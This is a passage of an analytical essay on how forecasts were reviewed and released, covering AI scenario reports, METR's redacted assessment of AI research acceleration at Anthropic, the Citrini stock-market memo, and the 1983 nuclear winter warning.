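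Strangers found other problems after release. In the comments under the AI Futures Project's launch post, one reader noticed a footnote in which world GDP grows by "200x orders of magnitude" during the 2030s. The intended figure was presumably 200 times, since 200 orders of magnitude is a one followed by 200 zeros. In a much longer comment, a reader objected that the story missed the obvious possibility that the American government would take over the AI companies. The law arguably allows it, and a presidential candidate could gain an edge over rivals by promising it.

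### Twenty experts and 512 possible worlds

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, involved outsiders much earlier. CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. In the calmest, AI runs into technical limits and ends up doing useful but narrow tasks. In others, states fight over it or people lose control of it.

To choose the scenarios, CFG listed 25 factors that could shape the future of AI and cut them to nine, each of which either happens or does not. One is whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, and another is whether at least 20 countries and regions sign a binding agreement to restrict the most powerful systems. Nine factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations. The staff discarded those they thought inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, mainly by checking pairs and triplets of factors. For example, they ruled out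 an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, which by itself eliminates 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. They then grouped the rest into about ten storylines.

The staff left out, for example, worlds in which anyone can download powerful AI models and no large-scale misuse follows. They did not think such worlds unlikely, but considered misuse more relevant to policymakers. The number of grim endings among the ten scenarios therefore doesn't indicate how likely a grim ending is. CFG decided not to give likelihoods, although one of the key takeaways at the top of the scenarios is that non-disruptive futures are "unlikely".

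The outside review drew on the Delphi method, in which experts comment in rounds and can revise their views after hearing the others'. CFG recruited 20 people from universities, civil society and government, and excluded anyone with a direct industry affiliation. It asked them whether the scenarios were plausible and what was missing, and asked specialists in subjects such as biosecurity and Chinese AI narrower questions. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and met in structured sessions in November. A few who missed the sessions sent comments or joined calls between January and April 2025.

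The reviewers could not veto anything, but their feedback changed the plot. CFG had assumed that a state-backed arms race would end in acute conflict. Some of the feedback suggested a long standoff between cautious powers instead, so CFG wrote both endings. This handles disagreement better than averaging the views, and it lets readers compare the two possibilities. However, readers aren't told who argued for which ending, or how many of the 20 reviewers found either one believable.

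The appendix names 18 people, three of them senior fellows at CFG. It also includes Kokotajlo, Lifland and Tom Davidson, whose model of AI progress came up earlier. Some of the same people worked on both projects, and CFG used AI 2027's estimates of computing power as a rough ceiling for its own, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right. Excluding industry did not prevent this overlap, which comes from a small community of forecasters rather than from companies.

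At least one inconsistency remained after the review. CFG's table of factors defines a narrow American lead over China as less than a year, but its explanation of the discarded combinations defines the same factor as a lead of at least a year. The experts commented on drafts of the scenarios, though, and may never have seen this passage.

Eight months was also long enough for the field to change. In January 2025, two months after the structured sessions, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that surprised many Western observers. CFG responded by giving one scenario a new ending, in which more countries share in advanced AI. Work on such late developments most needed a fresh look, but CFG acknowledges that it did this work without structured outside feedback.

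CFG's "Plateau" scenario already looks very unlike the world. In it, AI progress has levelled off by late 2026 because companies have run short of good data and investors, whereas METR's evidence from the same months points to acceleration. This doesn't count as a failed forecast, because CFG never claimed that the plateau was likely. Experts find it much easier to approve a set of possibilities than a dated prediction, since they need to agree only that each future could happen. But a policymaker who can prepare for only one or two of the ten scenarios has to get the odds elsewhere.

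### Reports for governments

The British Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, published its *AI 2030* scenarios while CFG was working on its own. CFG was somewhat reassured that the office had also built its scenarios by combining uncertain factors. Before the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the office had sketched five futures for 2030, including one in which AI disappoints. The office was both author and publisher, so outside experts could advise it but had no independent editor to back them up. As with CFG's scenarios, readers see disagreement as a choice of futures rather than as objections from particular people.

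The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, grew out of the same summit and involves many more governments. An interim version came out first, and the first full edition followed in January 2025, about 14 months after the summit. Its 96 contributors included an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The panel commented on the text, but the independent experts who wrote it kept full discretion over its content. A government could object through its nominee but could not strike out a sentence, whereas governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line.

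The International AI Safety Report describes disputed forecasts without trying to settle them. It says that AI capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. On whether people might lose control of AI, it reports that some experts find this implausible, some think it likely, and some see a modest risk that deserves attention because the outcome would be so bad. This makes it clear to ministers that experts disagree, but not how many hold each view. The range from slow to extremely rapid also rules out almost nothing, whereas AI 2027 is far easier to prove wrong, which is a strength in a forecast.

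Review on this scale is also too slow for a field that changes so quickly. The writers stopped work on 5 December 2024. About two weeks later, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done far better than earlier models on some of the hardest tests of programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio covered the news in a chair's note, so the most direct evidence on the pace of progress appeared outside the main text.

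By the autumn of 2025 the writers had concluded that a yearly report was too slow. *A deal not worth making*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, points to an article in which Bengio, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl explained why rapid progress had forced them to publish an early update. Two short updates appeared that October and November, and the second full edition followed in February 2026. The short updates let the writers make corrections between editions without reopening every chapter. Even this schedule would be slow for a forecast like the AI Futures Project's, which moved by years within months.

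### Evidence that only the reviewers saw

All these projects relied mainly on evidence that outsiders could look up, but most of the evidence on how quickly AI is speeding up AI research is inside a few companies. METR tried to obtain this evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is the source of the estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the AI Futures Project said the assessment was also the biggest single influence on its shorter forecasts that month.

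Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees. The data included test scores for models that Anthropic had not released.

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material, and it did both at the top of its report. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative for those conclusions. METR included a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but found some redactions hard to describe without revealing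 what Anthropic had asked it to withhold.

This protects the conclusion better than the reasoning. Anthropic could not make METR report slower progress than it had found. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. Another expert with the same data might reasonably have reached a different figure, but outside experts could not try because they did not have the redacted evidence.

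Mowshowitz pointed out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning anything that could stop research from speeding up further, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments. A doubled pace may be the start of a much larger acceleration if there is no bottleneck, but with a serious one it could be most of what AI assistance will add for some time. Forecasters who extrapolate from the estimate need to know which is the case, and here they have to trust METR's judgement.

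Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers speed up. Co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions more fully in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and so worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also said the information is commercially sensitive.

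The safety argument for the redactions is serious, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research would help anyone trying to do it. The argument is also convenient for a company that was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. Readers cannot tell how much safety and the share sale each contributed without seeing the redacted passages.

Anthropic's August risk report shows how much detail can be lost in a public version. The public version said that AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR was able to read. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from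 the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

The public sentence was literally compatible with all of this, but it would have left readers with a lower number in mind than the company's own staff had. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and said publicly, including to Boston 25 News' readers, that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. This correction is probably the best argument for letting a reviewer see confidential material, because nobody who had only the public version could have made it. It appeared in November, more than two months after the August wording was released.

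Trust in METR on the rest depends on its independence and its record. It takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it accepts access to their models and free usage, which it needs for its work. METR (2026) also openly criticised Anthropic in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report, writing that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the staff survey cited there provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions.

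Not all confidential reviews end with so much redacted. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could state that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the four companies had redacted anything that mattered to the report's conclusions. The autumn assessment was probably harder to publish because it was about what makes AI research go faster, which is what each company least wants the others to know.

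Three weeks before the assessment came out, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement under which six METR employees work with roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can demand only narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators with the lowest level of access, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish. Anthropic chooses the evaluators at every level, and no independent editor rules on redactions that METR disputes.

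## The Citrini memo of February 2026 and the stock market

On Sunday 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a story about AI, as a free newsletter post. Share prices fell the next morning. The story is written as a memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In the story, American unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, is 38% below its October 2026 peak. James van Geelen, who founded Citrini, worked out the scenario with Alap Shah, a technology investor who had suggested the idea. The only outside help they acknowledge is proofreading.

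### From coding agents to bad mortgages

The story starts with AI agents that write software well enough for companies to threaten to build their own instead of renewing a subscription, so software firms have to cut prices. ServiceNow, which charges for each user, also loses licences whenever its customers lay people off. It dismisses 15% of its staff and spends the savings on AI, and other threatened firms do the same.

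In the memo, ordinary people by 2027 have shopping agents that compare every price and avoid card fees of 2–3%. This ruins businesses that depend on habit, such as the delivery company DoorDash, and hurts American Express. More white-collar workers also lose their jobs. By the memo's figures, these workers hold half of all jobs but account for about three quarters of discretionary spending, so a 2% fall in their employment reduces that spending by 3–4%. Companies that sell to them lose revenue and buy more AI to protect their profits.

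In the memo's scenario, companies spend more on AI even as their sales fall, because it lets them cut their total costs. For example, a company that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen from $105 million to $90 million. AI therefore keeps improving during the recession, and the memo concludes that the loop has "no natural brake".

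The damage then reaches lenders. Software companies default on loans from private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system and get much of their money from the savings of life insurance customers. People with excellent credit records start to struggle with their mortgages. The memo projects that if the $13 trillion mortgage market cracks, share prices will end up about 57% below their peak.

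The preface calls this "a scenario, not a prediction" and denies that it is "AI doomer fan-fiction". The last lines remind readers that it is still February 2026 and that some of these events will certainly not happen. But the pages between contain invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the Financial Times, and an invented remark by Kevin Warsh as chair of the US Federal Reserve. Anyone who saw one of these passages alone on social media would have had only the future date to show that it was fiction. Psychologists have tested whether a fiction label keeps even the people who see it from being misled. The memo gives no probability for the scenario.

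### What fell on Monday, and why

The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies lost 821 points, or 1.7%. The table below combines figures from Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*, Fintool (2026), *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis* by the newsletter writer Linas, and a Deutsche Bank note that Fortune (2026) quoted.

| Index or company | Change on 23 February | In the memo? |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | about −1% | |
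| Fund of software shares | −4.8% | |
| KKR (private equity and credit) | −9% | Yes |
| American Express | −7.7% | Yes |
| DoorDash | −6.6% | Yes |
| ServiceNow | −4.6% | Yes |
| IBM | −13.15% | No |
| CrowdStrike (computer security) | −10.1% | No |
| Zscaler (computer security) | −9.9% | No |

The three largest falls were at companies that the memo never mentions. *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* (Small, 2026) gave the impression that Citrini had named the security firms, and other reporters used IBM's worst day since 2000 to illustrate the memo's effect. But *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns* (Horner, 2026) also connected IBM's fall with Anthropic's announcement of new abilities for its programming tool, Claude Code.

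Horner also pointed to President Trump's decision to raise global tariffs to 15% after the Supreme Court had ruled against his earlier ones. The ruling itself had not frightened investors, as shares rose slightly on the Friday before the memo (Citi, 2026). But investors were already worried about AI. On 12 February, ten days before the memo came out, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as traders sold shares in companies that AI might harm (Choe, 2026, *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*). That was a larger fall than on the Monday after the memo.

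Economists usually try to separate such causes with an event study. They estimate how much each share should have moved given the market that day, subtract this from the actual movement, and add up the differences over a few days:

cumulative abnormal return = sum of (actual return − expected return).

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) applied the method to several pieces of AI news and found the clearest pattern around 24 February. Some companies attracted unusual attention without falling much, which suggests that investors were distinguishing between business models rather than selling everything connected with AI. But the study's three-day window also contains the tariff news and the aftermath of Anthropic's announcement, so the study cannot isolate the memo's effect. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that the method is especially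 unreliable when markets are volatile or when an event's timing depends on market conditions. Both problems probably apply here, because van Geelen wrote the memo in response to that year's fall in software shares.

The best evidence that the memo moved stock prices comes from American Express and DoorDash. Each fell at least five percentage points more than the S&P 500. The memo described how each would lose its business, and neither sells programming tools that compete with Claude Code, so the memo probably caused a good part of both declines. How much it contributed to the fall in the whole index is unknown.

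### Objections to the economics and to the form

Two days after publication, Frank Flight (2026) of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, replied with a parody of the memo's opening and a long economic argument. He pointed out that advertised jobs for software engineers had risen 11% in a year and that the share of Americans using AI daily at work was stable. These figures are evidence against a collapse already under way in February 2026, but they are weak evidence about 2027.

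Flight also described a limit on automation that the memo had left out. Replacing office workers would take far more computing power than companies currently use. If they all try it at once, computing becomes more expensive, and people keep the jobs where computing costs more than they do. Van Geelen thinks the cost of a given task is falling instead, and estimated that it fell by a factor of perhaps 10 to 30 over the previous year. Flight's limit holds only if demand for computing grows faster than the cost of each task falls.

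Flight's other main objection concerns national accounts, in which

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports.

If measured output rises, at least one item on the right side of the accounting identity must rise too. The memo, however, describes "Ghost GDP", output that the accounts record but that never circulates through the economy. PYMNTS's *White House Economist Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* reported a similar complaint from Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, who said the memo "violates some of the basic accounting in economics".

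The objection applies more to the memo's phrase than to its scenario. Early in the scenario, consumer spending weakens while companies spend enormous sums on data centres, and GDP can grow in those conditions. By mid-2027 GDP is shrinking, which doesn't violate any accounting identity either.

A better version of the objection is that the money workers lose goes to someone else. In the memo's example, the company pays its employees $30 million less. Half of that goes to AI suppliers and the other half stays with the company, which can pay it to shareholders, invest it or lower its prices. Total spending falls only if the people who end up with the $30 million spend much less of it than the employees would have. Flight accepts that owners spend a smaller share of their income than workers do, but he doubts that the gap could seriously harm the economy unless governments failed to respond and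 profitable investments ran out.

Krugman reached a similar conclusion in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He could think of no case in which a new technology caused a financial crisis by wiping out an industry. Streaming destroyed video rental shops within a few years without a recession, and the technology boom of the 1990s caused one only when it ended. He allowed an exception if the losers carried heavy debts, because they might then have to cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs. He saw no evidence of this, but he did not discuss the mortgages and software loans that fill the second half of the memo. The disagreement depends on how indebted the affected households and companies are. Reviewers chosen for their knowledge of AI would have been poorly placed to judge that, because it requires knowledge of credit markets.

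A weaker form of the scenario has some historical support. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", a period of early British industrialisation when output per person grew but wages stagnated. The tech analyst Paul Kedrosky raised it in the memo's defence. This period shows that workers can miss out on the gains from technology for decades, but it doesn't show that banks fail as a result.

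Other criticism was about the memo's form. Yared also dismissed it as science fiction, according to Deep News' *White House Economist Dismisses AI Doomsday Report as "Science Fiction"*. Flight mocked the idea that anyone could infer the future of work "with significant certainty" from a hypothetical post, although the authors had not claimed certainty. Krugman compared the memo with Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened thousands of Americans in 1938 although the broadcasters announced several times that it was a drama. He put more blame on investors' nervousness than on the authors, and thought it remarkable that an essay with no new facts could move the market.

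However, a small fall in the market need not mean that investors panicked. Suppose the scenario would leave share prices 30% below their February level. If investors raise its probability by about three percentage points, a fall of about 1% in the index is appropriate (0.03 × 30% ≈ 1%). Investors can reasonably change their estimates without new facts if someone describes a possibility they had neglected. Whether three points was too much depends on the strength of the economic argument.

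### The authors' reply and the scenario's record

Both authors said the reaction surprised them. Van Geelen gave a probability only on 27 February, in a podcast interview transcribed in StationLM's *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). He put the scenario at "maybe 10, 15 percent" and explained that he had written it for investors, who should be able to picture a bad outcome as well as a good one. If that figure had been on the first page five days earlier, alarmed readers would have known that the lead author thought the crisis unlikely, and critics would have had an estimate to dispute.

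He agreed with Flight that AI can improve itself quickly without companies adopting it quickly. But he thought the usual S-shaped adoption curve measured the wrong thing, because it counts users rather than how much each user gets done. Nobody had to adopt spellcheck, he said, because it came with software people already had. AI agents could spread the same way.

Shah was less careful to separate scenario from forecast. The day after publication, he discussed a 5% cut in white-collar employment within 18 months. Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) called this a scenario, while Financial Express reported that Shah "predicts" it. By the memo's ratio, a cut of that size would reduce discretionary spending by 7.5–10%, so if this was a prediction, Shah expected a large part of the memo's story to come true by August 2027. He also called for a tax on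 windfall gains from AI.

So far, share prices have matched the memo more closely than the causes have. In the memo, the market peaks in October 2026. The real S&P 500 reached its highest point to date early that month, and figures in *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year* (Ma, 2026) imply that it had fallen about 6% by 8 November. The consultancy Capital Economics expected the index to end 2027 at 17% below its peak, but because AI investment would slow in 2027 and shrink in 2028. In the memo, AI spending keeps growing throughout the crisis. A crash caused by disappointing returns from AI would therefore resemble the one in Citrini's memo but contradict its explanation.

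Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, could lead to the same mistake. At the time of van Geelen's interview, the odds of the scenario on one of them were 11.6%. Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?* explains that the bet pays out if three of five economic conditions occur before July 2028. The conditions include unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500, both of which an ordinary financial crisis could produce. If the memo is right, a recession should be visible by the middle of 2027 and the market should crash that November, so its main predictions can't be tested yet.

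### Forecasters who can trade

Investors can profit from a forecast because it is right or because other people believe it. Someone with a short position, a bet that a share will fall, gains as soon as the forecast persuades other people to sell, even if it later proves wrong. *Short Campaigns by Hedge Funds* found that when funds publicly attack a company they have bet against, its shares typically do about 7% worse than expected. But an investor who sincerely bets on a bad forecast loses money, which is a stronger penalty than most think tanks face. Van Geelen became well known by announcing a bet against Silicon Valley Bank a few months before it collapsed, and anyone could see both the forecast and the bet.

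The Citrini memo contains no statement of its authors' holdings. According to Fahrutdinov's *"Alchemist" who earned 200%*, van Geelen later told Bloomberg that his firm had no short positions in ServiceNow, DoorDash or American Express. The firm's model portfolio held AI companies such as Nvidia and, he admitted, was not built for a financial crisis. This makes a scheme to profit from the sell-off unlikely. It doesn't quite show that the firm had no stake, because in the memo Nvidia earns record revenues while the rest of the economy sinks.

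Van Geelen's account also does not cover Shah, who is chief investment officer of another firm, Lotus Technology Management, and runs Littlebird, a company that sells an AI assistant. eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI* observed that people might accuse him of "talking his book" (promoting his own investments). Nobody has shown that either man traded on the memo. But on Monday morning readers had to decide whether to sell before they learned about these interests.

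Rules for investment research would probably not have helped them. The main US rules come from FINRA, which regulates brokers, and apply to the firms it supervises, whereas Citrini is a research publisher. Even supervised firms can publish a good deal that the rules do not cover. According to the small print under Flight's reply, it is not investment research, contains only generic information about the economy, and is not subject to FINRA's research rules or the European Union's equivalent. Citrini could not easily have described its memo that way, since the memo names companies and gives their stock market symbols, but as an independent publisher it probably did not need to.

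Laws against market manipulation reach further. IR Impact's *How long do you have to be ‘short’?* (2025) describes a case in which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, accused a fund manager of publishing opinions about shares, then trading against his own recommendations once prices moved. A law firm responded by petitioning for clear rules on when investors may trade after speaking publicly. Such a case would be harder to bring over a scenario, because an author who has told nobody to buy or sell has given no advice to trade against. A short list of the authors' market positions, with a promise to report any trades in the following week, would help readers more than a prosecution years later.

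Review before publication creates a risk in finance because a reviewer can trade on what she reads. When the investigator Harry Markopolos published an attack on General Electric in 2019, he disclosed that an outside party had reviewed an advance copy and would pay him a percentage of its profits from trading in the company's securities. In a public comment to FINRA, Thacher complained that readers never learned when that party closed its positions. An economist who had read the Citrini memo on the Friday could have questioned "Ghost GDP" and asked for a probability, but she could also have sold American Express that afternoon. Anyone sending out such a scenario for comment would need reviewers to agree not to trade until it is public.

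## Nuclear winter in 1983: a magazine article before the journal paper

The Citrini memo acknowledged no outside help except proofreading. In 1983, the scientists who first warned of a nuclear winter showed their work to almost 100 colleagues and sent it to a leading journal. The public still read about it in a Sunday magazine nearly eight weeks before the journal published the paper.

### Smoke, darkness and cold

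A nuclear war would set cities on fire, producing sooty smoke. A thick layer of soot absorbs sunlight, warming the air around it and leaving the ground below dark and cold. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay there for years.

Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, calculated how cold the land would become after a nuclear war. Carl Sagan, an astronomer, was already famous for his television series *Cosmos*. Their main case was a war between the United States and the Soviet Union with 5,000 megatons of explosions, less than half of what the two countries had. Smoke and dust would circle the Northern Hemisphere within two weeks. Daylight would fall to a few percent of normal and land temperatures to between −15°C and −25°C, and frost would last for months even after a summer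 war. (Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* mistakenly presents these temperatures as falls in the global average.) The team was surprised to find that 100 megatons, less than 1% of the arsenals, might be enough to cause a nuclear winter if every bomb fell on a city.

These results depended heavily on how much smoke the fires would make. Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an essay for the journal Foreign Affairs, listed the assumptions. In the main case, 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn, each square centimetre loses 1.5 grams of material, and 3.6% of that rises as smoke:

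230,000 km² × 1.5 g/cm² × 3.6% ≈ 124 million tonnes.

That is more than half of the roughly 225 million tonnes in the main case. If only 1.8% rose as smoke, the total would shrink by more than a quarter.

For the 100-megaton war, the team assumed that 3.3% of the burning material in city centres becomes smoke, three times the share in the main case. But the result also has a physical explanation. Smoke lets through a fraction e^(−τ) of direct sunlight, where τ is the optical depth, a measure of how strongly the smoke blocks light. The abstract of *Nuclear winter* gives an optical depth above 2 for the small war, so less than 14% of direct sunlight gets through. Doubling the smoke cuts this to less than 2%. The first 100 million tonnes or so therefore block most of the direct sunlight, and a war 50 times larger can block only a little more.

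### The order of release

| Date in 1983 | What happened | Who could examine the work |
|---|---|---|
| 22–26 April | Closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts | Almost 100 scientists |
| 30 October | Sagan's article in Parade, a Sunday newspaper supplement | More than 10 million people received the summary, without the methods |
| 31 October–1 November | Public conference in Washington | Scientists and reporters |
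| 23 December | Paper in Science | Anyone with access to the journal |

The Parade article came out the day before the conference. Shortform's *Nuclear Winter Theory and Merchants of Doubt* incorrectly puts it three days before. Ehrlich gives the conference's dates in *The cold and the dark*, the book of the conference. Sagan's Foreign Affairs essay came out after the conference, while the paper was still in press.

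The April meeting was solicited feedback, like the comments on drafts of AI 2027. But according to Shortform, the organisers approved the public conference only after the work had passed this review and biologists had found it convincing enough to write a companion paper. Science ran its own peer review and, according to Smithsonian magazine, had accepted the paper before Sagan went to Parade. He was therefore not avoiding peer review, but for 54 days the public had no paper to check his summary against.

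### What the April reviewers could check

The one-dimensional model followed a single column of air from the ground up and calculated how soot in the column would absorb sunlight, how fast the soot would fall, and how the temperature would change at each height. Reviewers could check this physics and compare the method with real events, since Sagan, Pollack and Toon had used similar calculations to reproduce the slight cooling that follows large volcanic eruptions. They could also question the assumptions about smoke, though nobody could run an experiment to settle them.

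They could not work out the effects of wind from a single column of air. Wind would thin the smoke in some places and thicken it in others, carry some of it to where rain falls, and bring mild sea air over the land. In Foreign Affairs, Sagan estimated that air circulation might reduce the cooling in the Northern Hemisphere by about 30%, but he left this correction out of the rest of the essay "to provide a small margin of safety". He also left out an effect that might have prolonged the cold. A margin of safety makes sense when planning food stores, but it means the published figure is no longer the author's best estimate.

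The reviewers could have asked the team to wait for a three-dimensional model. That would have improved the estimate but left it uncertain, because the three-dimensional models available had serious gaps. According to a 1985 report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, models that could simulate smoke moving around the globe had very few vertical layers and could not yet represent in detail the cloud processes that remove most of the smoke.

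Parade readers learned only part of this. In the Parade article *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) acknowledged that winds would thin the clouds over the Northern Hemisphere and that the cold might last longer than the team had calculated. But he did not mention that the model was one-dimensional, and he told readers that the team's job had included working out how the particles "spread in longitude and latitude". In Foreign Affairs, he correctly wrote that the calculations "neglect the spreading in latitude and longitude". Perhaps he was thinking of rough side estimates when he wrote the Parade description, but a Parade reader would have imagined a much more complete model than the team had.

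The article also said that more than 100 scientists had carefully scrutinised the results and that they seemed to agree on the overall conclusion. Critics who interviewed people from the April meeting heard about more disagreement, and they complained that Sagan would not release the transcript. Without it, outsiders had to rely on the authors' account of what the reviewers had concluded. A list of readers proves little about whether they agreed. In Foreign Affairs, Sagan thanked more than 30 people for discussing or reviewing an earlier version, including the physicist Edward Teller, who later argued against him before Congress.

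### Why Sagan did not wait

Sagan thought nuclear war was the greatest danger facing humanity, while some officials in the Reagan administration thought the country could survive or even win one. Smithsonian magazine reports that he believed science alone would not make the danger real to them, and that he would have to use his fame. His co-authors needed his fame too. Three of them worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, whose director objected to the work because he feared antagonising the administration. Pollack, one of the three, called Sagan, who persuaded the director to withdraw his objections. The director was in the best position to hold the work back, and he was worried about politics rather than the smoke estimates, which is a good reason not to give an author's employer a veto.

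In Parade, Sagan also argued that scientific caution works badly when billions of lives are at stake. Researchers had underestimated fallout and missed the damage to the ozone layer, so he thought they were more likely to have overlooked further harm than to have exaggerated. He acknowledged that the team might have left out something important and that the effects could be milder. In October 1983, he said that they might all have made a serious mistake but that he "wouldn't want to bet my life on it", as quoted in WNYC's *How the Threat of Nuclear Winter Changed the Cold War*.

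This is a sound argument for warning people before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't explain why the warning had to come eight weeks before the paper, when governments had been building these arsenals for decades.

Critics thought the magazine article came first for publicity. They pointed out that a Washington public relations firm, Porter Novelli, had received an $80,000 retainer before the April meeting began. That suggests the organisers expected the reviewers to approve, although a large conference needs months of preparation and they could still have cancelled it. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) quotes Porter as saying that the American invasion of Grenada helped the press coverage, because reporters there soon ran out of news under the military's restrictions and needed another story.

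Disarmament campaigners were delighted. In Time's *Two new portraits of doomsday add fuel to the arms debate*, the head of the campaign for a nuclear freeze said that nobody could dismiss the study as activists' rhetoric. But Sagan recommended deep cuts in nuclear arsenals when he announced the findings, which gave people who disliked the recommendation a reason to distrust the science.

### How the estimate changed

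In 1986, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published a reappraisal in Foreign Affairs. Their three-dimensional model accounted for winds spreading the smoke unevenly, rain removing some of it, and the oceans warming the land. It predicted much milder and shorter cooling, which people began to call a nuclear autumn. Thompson and Schneider now considered a global apocalypse extremely unlikely, but they still thought that disrupted weather, fallout and the loss of basic services might together threaten more people than the explosions. The correction appeared in the journal that had carried Sagan's policy essay, so it probably reached many of the same officials, but most Parade readers will never have seen it.

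The original team also revised its work. In 1983 it had projected average cooling of 10–25°C over land, and 30–35°C deep inside the continents. *Climate and Smoke* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1990) described those figures as first-order estimates that had assumed average annual sunlight and treated land and ocean separately. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reports that improved models in the early 1990s still gave average cooling of 10–20°C over land after a large war. The critic Russell Seitz nevertheless wrote in a 2011 letter to Nature, reproduced in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (Seitz, 2016), that better models had "dramatically reduced" the projected cooling. His description is fair for the most extreme figures, but less so for the averages.

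Sagan's next public warning was more clearly wrong. In January 1991, he warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of southern Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The smoke darkened and cooled the Gulf region, but little of it reached the stratosphere, and the disruption in Asia did not happen. Sagan later counted this among his mistakes. The episode shows that he had been too confident about how high the smoke would rise. It is weak evidence about nuclear war, though, because burning oil wells differ from burning cities, and Scouras and colleagues explain that the height smoke reaches depends on how intense the fire is.

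Researchers still disagree about nuclear winter. In 2007, a group including Toon and Turco studied a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs over cities. They estimated that about 5 million tonnes of soot would rise and cool the world by about 1.25°C. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory modelled the fires of a similar war in more detail, and found that less than 0.25 million tonnes reached the stratosphere and that no nuclear winter followed. But according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), the Los Alamos model also showed cooling of as much as 2°C when the team put 5 million tonnes of soot directly into the stratosphere. The two groups therefore agree fairly well about what soot does once it gets that high, but disagree about how much material a city contains to burn and whether the fires would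 merge into a firestorm, which carries smoke much higher. In 2020, a third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found a stronger effect than Los Alamos had, but it faded sooner than in some earlier studies.

Congress had asked for the National Academies' report because of such contradictions. The committee did no modelling. It found that many earlier studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than countries now possess, and that some had assumed countries would use their whole arsenals when about half was more likely. It considered the physical uncertainties about fires and emissions especially large, and recommended that researchers compare their models on common scenarios. At the launch, the Academies urged people to focus less on extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. Ross's (2025)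 article about the report, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, is subtitled "Scientists Are Divided".

### What the early release gained and cost

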